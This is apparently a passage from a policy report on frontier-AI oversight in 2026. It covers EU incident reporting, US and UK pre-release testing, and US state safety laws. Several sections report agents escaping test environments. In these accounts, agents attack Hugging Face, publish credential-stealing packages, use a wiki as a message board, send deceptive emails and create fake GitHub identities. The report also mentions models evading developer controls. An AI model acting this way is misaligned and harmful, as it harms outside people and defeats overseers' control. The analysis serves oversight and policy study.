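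The CMA therefore looks at deals and market shares, while the AI Office looks at models. For example, the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that the partnership didn't qualify for investigation under British merger law. That inquiry would not have revealed whether an OpenAI model could help with a cyberattack.

A safety regulator could still use the CMA's kind of information. If five hospital products depend on Dunlin, one flaw could affect all five, and officials could use a map of commercial relationships to see whom to warn. The CMA also has long experience of combining notices with monitoring. Companies in Britain generally don't have to notify it of a merger, so its staff look for unreported deals.

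### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, although the code of practice has a staged schedule for companies that have signed it. Schwab and colleagues consider the missing deadline a weakness because it makes a breach hard to prove.

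The definition of a serious incident causes more trouble, for reasons that Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). The EU's legislators first wrote the Act for finished AI systems with a specific purpose, and didn't adapt the definition when they added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights protections, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attack that steals data or takes over computers may not fit any of these, even if it shows that a developer has lost control of its model.

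The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The code of practice uses similar wording, but neither document binds the courts.

Developers of systemic-risk models report to the AI Office, while makers of high-risk AI products generally report to national authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports or publish them. A 2026 amendment sends some product reports directly to the AI Office, which should help. But Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of their twenty jurisdictions responsible for bringing all the reports together. If the same failure appeared in models from three developers, each would report only the failure in its own model.

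### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reached external systems during tests strained these rules. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own test runs.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face and also informed the EU's AI Office. It filed another report about its agents using a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen recounts that the Commission confirmed in September that it had received this report but wouldn't say when, and that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before acknowledging it publicly.

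Outside researchers revealed a third incident in September. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office, and that it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If OpenAI knew about RubyGems in May and had reported it then, officials would have had about two months before the attack on Hugging Face to ask how the company contained its agents.

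OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the wiki incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. He suggests that the code made it easier to decide to report, since its signatories agree that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI reported agents chatting on a little-used wiki but not the RubyGems incident, in which agents tried to steal credentials. This suggests that the AI Office can't assume that the reports it receives describe the most serious incidents.

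### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

The text of the Act alone probably doesn't cover this case. The only relevant harm is serious harm to property, but nothing physical broke, and Bastians and Herbosch think "property" appears to mean physical objects in this context.

Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI nevertheless had to report the incident. The Commission's guidelines mention cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", which means copying a model's weights out of a secure environment. They read this as covering attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the word "self" implies that the model may be the one acting, and the code separately lists a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks among the risks that developers must manage. They add that covering only attacks on a model would defeat the purpose of incident reports, which is to tell the authority about risks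 that only developers can see.

They then have to show that the Act covered the models involved. The main one was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which raises the dispute over research and testing described earlier. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. Since an incident counts even if a model led to it only indirectly, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part.

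This is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but a less secure basis for a fine. A company could fairly object that it can't be punished for not following non-binding guidelines. The argument also depends on a coincidence of timing. If the internal model had acted alone, or OpenAI had released Sol a few months later, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. Herbosch sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so the AI Office has probably heard this reasoning, although he and Bastians don't write on the panel's behalf.

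In October the Commission asked both companies to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go further than incident reports, which cover only what a company judges to be serious.

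The Commission has not confirmed the formal investigations expected in December or January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission bases its cases on that failure, it may never have to decide whether the incidents were reportable, which would leave other developers unsure what they must report.

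### What the EU and California both miss

California's law has its own definition of a reportable incident, which New York has since adopted, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the Californian and EU rules and found that they share several gaps.

The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, drawing on rules for disease outbreaks, finance, aviation and other fields. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. Five incidents qualified for full escalation and two for a lesser alert, and the researchers discarded the other three. Ten cases is a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some differently, but the exercise showed where in the process an incident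 can be missed.

Both laws usually require harm to have happened already. Gomez and colleagues think this is a mistake for dangers that a developer sees first. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn how the thief used them. The victim of a later attack may not know where the attacker's model came from. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". It is also a good reason to combine notices with monitoring, since the authority may be the only body that hears from both the developer and the victim.

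The table compares the two regimes, including the Commission's non-binding additions to the EU's.

| Event | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, with no known harm | Reportable on the Commission's reading | Not reportable without death or injury |
| A model attacks outside computers, but nobody is hurt | Arguably reportable if serious | Often not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable only if it leads to a listed harm or serious breach | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
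| A near miss | No separate duty to report | No separate duty to report |
| Many small incidents with one cause | No duty to combine them | No duty to combine them |

A near miss is an event that almost caused serious harm. Schwab and colleagues explain that under the EU's code, the AI Office learns of a near miss fastest through an updated framework or model report, and only if the developer judges that the event seriously weakens the safety case. The developer therefore decides whether the AI Office hears about a near miss involving its model.

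Small related incidents can also go unreported. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at one point was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. A single image might not count as a serious incident, but the total plainly does. EU financial law already requires banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause. An AI rule could do the same, for instance by requiring a report once 100 complaints in a month shared a cause, whatever their severity.

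Some harms have no clear beginning or end, such as a chatbot gradually worsening some users' mental health. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on a normal rate for such harms and requiring a report when the rate rises above it. They acknowledge that this needs common definitions and much better data. Notices could help by requiring Lanner to state at release how it would measure such harm and what rate it expected. Officials would then have a baseline from the first day, and Lanner couldn't choose a more flattering measure later.

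The near-miss problem is easier to fix. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that California require reports of events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm results. This rule is better than asking a company to judge how much an event raises the risk of catastrophe. It would produce more reports, so the authority would need staff to read them. Bastians and Herbosch also suggest protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do. The protection should cover only the reported event, since a company could otherwise excuse careless testing by filing promptly.

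### Can monitoring replace advance notice?

A government with a small budget might choose to skip notices and only monitor the market. It would avoid paperwork about models that developers later cancel. It could also catch models like Knot, which fall below any compute threshold, and models from foreign developers who ignore the law.

This works best for models that the developer runs on its own servers. If officials discover that Dunlin helps with cyberattacks, Lanner can change its filters the same day or shut off access. That can prevent further harm, though some people may already have been hurt.

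When a model's weights can be downloaded, even good monitoring may reveal a problem too late for the authority to solve it. Suppose Sanderling's developer uploads the weights and officials start testing the same day. Three weeks later, they find that the model gives substantial help with cyberattacks. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw Sanderling, and the site that hosts it will probably comply, but thousands of people may have copies by then.

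With a month's notice and early access to the weights, officials could have made the same discovery before the upload. They could have pressed the developer to delay the release, or at least warned hospitals and banks to prepare. Even if the developer had refused access or ignored their concerns, officials would have been no worse off than under monitoring alone.

Monitoring is weakest for internal models, because outsiders may notice them only when something escapes, as happened in July. For both internal models and open weights, advance notice gives regulators time that they can't regain by monitoring later.

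Notices can't replace monitoring either. People modify downloaded models in thousands of ways, and no authority could handle a notice for every version, so officials have to choose the most popular or worrying variants for testing. They can do this more efficiently if they know which large models are about to appear. The EU's notice often arrives months before release, but developers don't have to state in it whether they plan to publish the weights. If the form required this, officials would know which models to examine first.

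## What have the United States and Britain learned from reporting orders and voluntary access?

The EU wrote its notification duty into a statute. The United States introduced one by presidential order in 2023, abandoned it less than fifteen months later, and has since relied mainly on companies agreeing to let officials test their models. Britain has relied on such agreements from the start. Officials in both countries have learned things from testing that they couldn't have learned from a notification form, but they haven't been able to count on keeping their access.

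### The 2023 reporting order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report their protections against theft and the results of the model's safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Lanner, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, would have had to report Plover, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but not the smaller Dunlin.

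The government began to apply the duty three months later, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The order couldn't guarantee that, because it required reports but gave officials no power to block a release. Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but didn't yet have to follow a common standard, so officials would have struggled to compare results across companies.

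In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine by requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The department never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

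The duty had operated for about a year when it was revoked. The public doesn't know how many companies reported in that time, what they sent, or whether officials did anything differently as a result, so nobody outside government can say how much knowledge the government lost. The loss of early warning is clearer, because Lanner would have reported Plover while it was still a plan, whereas the arrangements that followed mostly begin once a model exists.

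The revocation ended the reporting duty, but WSGR Data Advisor points out that the president can still use the power behind it to demand information from companies about commercial capabilities that affect national security. A future president could restore the reports by signing another order, and the next could cancel them again. If Congress had passed the duty as a law, ending it would have required Congress to repeal that law.

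### Testing by agreement

The US government's testing programme continued after the reporting duty ended. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shifted its focus towards national security, and renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026, CAISI also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

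According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, testers can examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Developers often give testers versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that the developers still hadn't released.

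If Plover refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, officials can't tell whether it has the ability to help. Removing the safeguards lets them measure that ability directly and then find out separately how hard the safeguards are to break. A written notice would give them only Lanner's own measurement, and they would have to trust how Lanner had scored the refusals.

The arrangement has no basis in statute. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot demand documents or delay a release. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally skip the tests and release the model. CAISI is also small, with fewer than 200 staff, and exposed to political pressure. The White House removed CAISI's newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because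 he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

Forty evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements is about two a month, a respectable rate for a young office. But NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or the results, and NIST credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements" without giving an example. The tests have probably taught officials a good deal, given the access they had, but outsiders have to take this on trust, much as they do with the EU's notices.

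Coverage was also incomplete. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta had not joined by late June, when the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave pre-release access a more formal structure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't specify which models those are. It directs officials to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then decides which models exceed it.

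The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. If Lanner took part, it could first ask whether Plover, still in development, met the definition. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner", such as a bank or power company, received the model, so a review could take place well before the public launch. Finally, it could help officials choose those partners. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for access.

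Cooper and colleagues observe that a test of ability departs from the federal government's earlier compute thresholds. It could catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, such as Knot, the distilled model that a compute threshold missed in an earlier example. But because the test measures only cyber abilities, the definition could exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at helping someone make a pathogen. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements.

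Because the threshold is secret, Lanner can't work out whether Plover qualifies, and the government has to share its assessment only "as appropriate". According to WSGR Data Advisor, the order also sets no deadline for a reply and gives a developer little opportunity to challenge the answer. In the EU, Lanner would know the threshold and could submit evidence to contest a classification.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to fail them and a hostile government could learn what worries American officials. The lack of an outside check is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on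 developers for money, assess the standard. This would take extra time, but experts could catch mistakes without the tests being published.

The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. It doesn't require a developer to tell the government that a model exists, so if Lanner never asked about Plover, the order would give officials no new way to find out about it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

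### A framework that few people have read

A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August, officials presented it to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but they had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the system "de facto" licensing.

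Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. Her source said that officials had defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. Testers would therefore see the safeguards that customers would get, but companies would have little time to fix a serious weakness, as with a notice sent just before release.

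Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework. This omission is serious because early access matters most for models that no one can withdraw after release. The best-known developers of such models are Chinese and might well refuse to take part. American developers of open models might agree, but Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

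Under one reported provision, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of it. The framework might therefore restrict internal deployment, which other rules barely address, for up to 30 days. However, Lanner's engineers could have used Plover freely for months before the review began.

Keeping the rules private also favours the companies that attended the briefing. Semafor pointed out that firms left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Publishing the definitions, deadlines and confidentiality rules would address most of this objection,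 and the technical tests could remain classified.

### The limits of "voluntary"

Anthropic learned within days of the June order how much pressure the government could apply. It had given officials a preview of its new model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. On 9 June it released the model to the public as Fable 5, a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Reports soon followed that users could get around the safeguards.

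On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to stop any foreign national from using either model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the ban also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate American users from everyone else, so it shut off access for all customers.

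The government let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

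The developer of the next model had a smoother launch, but perhaps no more freedom. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before the model's debut on 9 July. Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later that month. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

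The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that might not reassure developers because, as WSGR Data Advisor had already noted, the disclaimer doesn't mention export controls. A model that the NSA has singled out for its hacking ability is an obvious candidate for such controls. RUSI draws the same lesson from the June episode, writing that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

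This pressure could encourage or discourage cooperation. HSF Kramer thinks it makes staying out of the scheme risky, and that Anthropic's decision to negotiate rather than sue may have served the company well. But Anthropic had also cooperated before the ban, and that didn't protect it. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should take part but volunteer as few alarming results as possible. CAISI depends on developers' trust, yet it works under the same commerce secretary who signed the ban.

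For developers, the result has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its safeguards. Under a licensing law, the regulator would normally have to publish its criteria and decide by a deadline, and developers could appeal. In June, Anthropic received only a letter and an hour and a half's notice. However, the letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5.

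The administration nevertheless continued to prefer promises to legislation. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls.

### Compulsory reports return

Nine days later, on 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced a new reporting duty for incidents rather than training runs. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The task force declared that companies must disclose such incidents and fix their causes. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after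 Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step.

The first application was about five months old when Anthropic explained where it had come from. Even a government department affected by an AI model's behaviour may need the developer to tell it what happened. That is a good argument for a reporting duty, but this one is weakly specified. The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

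A company trying to obey would also need to know what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and to whom. California's law answers these questions, and the EU's does so less clearly. If the rules don't answer them, officials will probably hear most from companies already inclined to report.

By November the task force was also discussing how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Reports from victims would help officials check what developers tell them. But the federal law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks, which is part of the legal basis for collecting these reports, was due to expire in December.

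### What Britain learned by testing

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading developers have let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to. Bloomberg considers it the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The institute's tests in July 2026 show what officials can learn only by running a model themselves. It was measuring how well models could hack, so it gave them internet access and turned off important safeguards. The models then went beyond the test environment and targeted real people and organisations. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the nineteen unauthorised actions mentioned in the previous section, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate the people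 who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The institute explained that the nineteen actions came from a few connected behaviours, not nineteen separate escapes. One chain of behaviour can produce many actions, so the results don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test to real targets.

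British officials could not have learned this in advance from a notice, since the developers may not have known it themselves. The officials also learned about their own methods, and are now building tighter network controls and monitoring that can detect such behaviour as it happens. An authority that only reads reports never acquires this kind of skill. But testing creates risks that reading reports does not, such as accidentally sending deceptive emails to strangers, so a government that wants to test dangerous models needs to pay for secure facilities first.

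### The White House's request

In September, the institute lost access to some of the most important new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied because "they're American companies".

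Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from all but a set of American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The White House's reason had some merit, because a country may want to repair its own government computers before anyone else has a model that can find unknown flaws in them. But this justifies a short delay much better than it justifies releasing a model to the public while a close ally's testers are still waiting. There had also been an earlier interruption in June, when an export ban covered every foreign national and so, as worded, would have shut out British testers too.

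The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies may now share their models but don't have to. For several weeks, a decision in Washington had kept Britain's institute, one of the most capable testing bodies in the world, from doing part of its job, and British ministers had no legal means to challenge that decision.

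### Depth against reliability

The American and British experience makes it possible to compare several arrangements by what officials receive and by who can take it away.

| Arrangement | What officials receive | What can end or interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| American reporting order, 2023 | Training plans, security measures and test results | A new president, as happened in 2025 |
| CAISI agreements | Direct testing, often without safeguards | The developer or the administration |
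| American framework, August 2026 | Up to 30 days' access to closed models, reportedly | The developer or the administration |
| American incident directive, October 2026 | Reports of security incidents | Companies may ignore it, since it names no penalties |
| British testing access | Direct testing before release | The developer, or the American government |
| EU notice under Article 52 | An estimate of training compute and the method | A change in EU law |

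Direct testing gives officials much better technical knowledge than any of the forms. The EU's notice wouldn't have revealed that Mythos 5 would invent identities to deceive software maintainers. But a test before release is far from conclusive. RUSI notes that developers admit many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that results depend heavily on the tools a model has.

Defenders of voluntary access argue that companies are more open because the testers can't punish them. Some evidence supports this. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, yet they have routinely given CAISI versions with the safeguards removed. If a law required the same access, companies might reluctantly provide only the minimum and have lawyers present.

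The events of June weaken that argument, at least in the United States. CAISI has no power to punish anyone, but the department it belongs to took two models off the market within hours. Developers will probably judge the government as a whole rather than one office, so an informal arrangement can't do much to protect those who are candid. A law could protect them better by limiting how officials may use what they learn in testing, while leaving officials free to act on other evidence.

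The advantage of requiring notice by law is that the developer can't withdraw from the requirement. Suppose Lanner fell out with the government in July over a military contract and ended its testing agreement. Officials would lose their access to Plover just before its release. If a statute had also required a notice in January, they would still know that Plover was coming and could prepare. A presidential order is less secure than a statute, because a duty that rests only on an order can disappear in a day, as the 2023 order showed.

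A legal duty might also make voluntary testing harder to interrupt. RUSI argues that companies negotiating alone with a government have little leverage, and that a shared standard would help them resist pressure. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse the White House or disappoint the British institute, and only refusing the White House looked likely to hurt them. If British law had required notice of any frontier model before its sale in Britain, the companies could have cited that obligation to the White House.

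The two approaches therefore work best together, with a short notice required by law and deeper testing done by agreement. The notice should cover models with downloadable weights, which the American framework appears to leave out, and should arrive early enough for testers to book time and secure their equipment. Some bills before Congress would go further and make testing compulsory. Britain can't compel a company in California to allow testing, so a notice tied to British sales is the more realistic first step. It wouldn't have given the institute access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but British officials would have known weeks earlier which model the institute wouldn't get to test.

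## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

While the federal government relied on agreements that either side could end, three states put developers' duties into law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish safety documents and to send other reports to the state in confidence. None requires a notice for each new model. New York does require large developers to register, but registration only identifies the companies and gives officials very little information about what they are building.

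### A shared template

Illinois was the third state to use the same core template, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2023 federal order used the same threshold, so the laws cover Lanner's Plover but not Dunlin. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or starts to train such a model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

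| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each release | The same | The same |
| Large developers send to the state | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus registration details | The same as California |
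| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a shorter release report, but they don't need a framework. In California, the penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a model the size of Plover could ignore these duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

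The fines are low even for large companies. The EU could fine a company that barely met the $500 million revenue test up to €15 million. New York's legislature originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

### What California's developers publish

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

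These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definition, which requires a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that defrauded thousands of pensioners of $100 million.

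The release report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already tend to publish with a major model.

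Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. They must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to send that version to the state, so officials who want it have to ask for it or go to court.

The list also omits training compute. California therefore regulates models by a number that it doesn't require anyone to report.

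### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing.

This is the closest thing in SB 53 to advance notice of a model. Suppose Lanner reports at the end of each quarter. It starts training Plover in March, its engineers begin using the model in July, and the release is planned for October. The office might first hear of Plover at the end of September, a few days before the public does. Even then, it might not, because the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and Lanner could describe the risks of its internal models as a group. The EU would have received a compute estimate in January but might not have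 learned anything about the engineers' use of the model before release.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Most incidents count only if they have already caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke it.

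The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish an anonymous, combined account of the incidents each year, but only from 1 January 2027, so the public has had no official summary of SB 53's first year. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, because if an account lists two incidents among half a dozen well-known companies, readers may try to guess which companies were involved.

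By the same date, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but the department will have to rely largely on public evidence to apply them. SB 53 doesn't give it a list of models and their compute, which would show how many models are just below the threshold and whether any of them are as capable as those above it.

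### The first year of SB 53

The most serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in favour of a narrower one. By August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

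The state used older powers instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its heading doesn't cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. If that's true, a regulator would have wanted to hear about those signs, but SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report them.

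Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX three days earlier, also under the unfair competition law. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Even if only a small share of those proves serious, the state's first annual summary could list almost no incidents for the same period.

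California has not announced a penalty under SB 53. The best-documented allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, and concerns OpenAI's framework. In May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it one of three tiers for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is "confident" that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project objects has no category for loss of control. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

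### Frameworks that promise little

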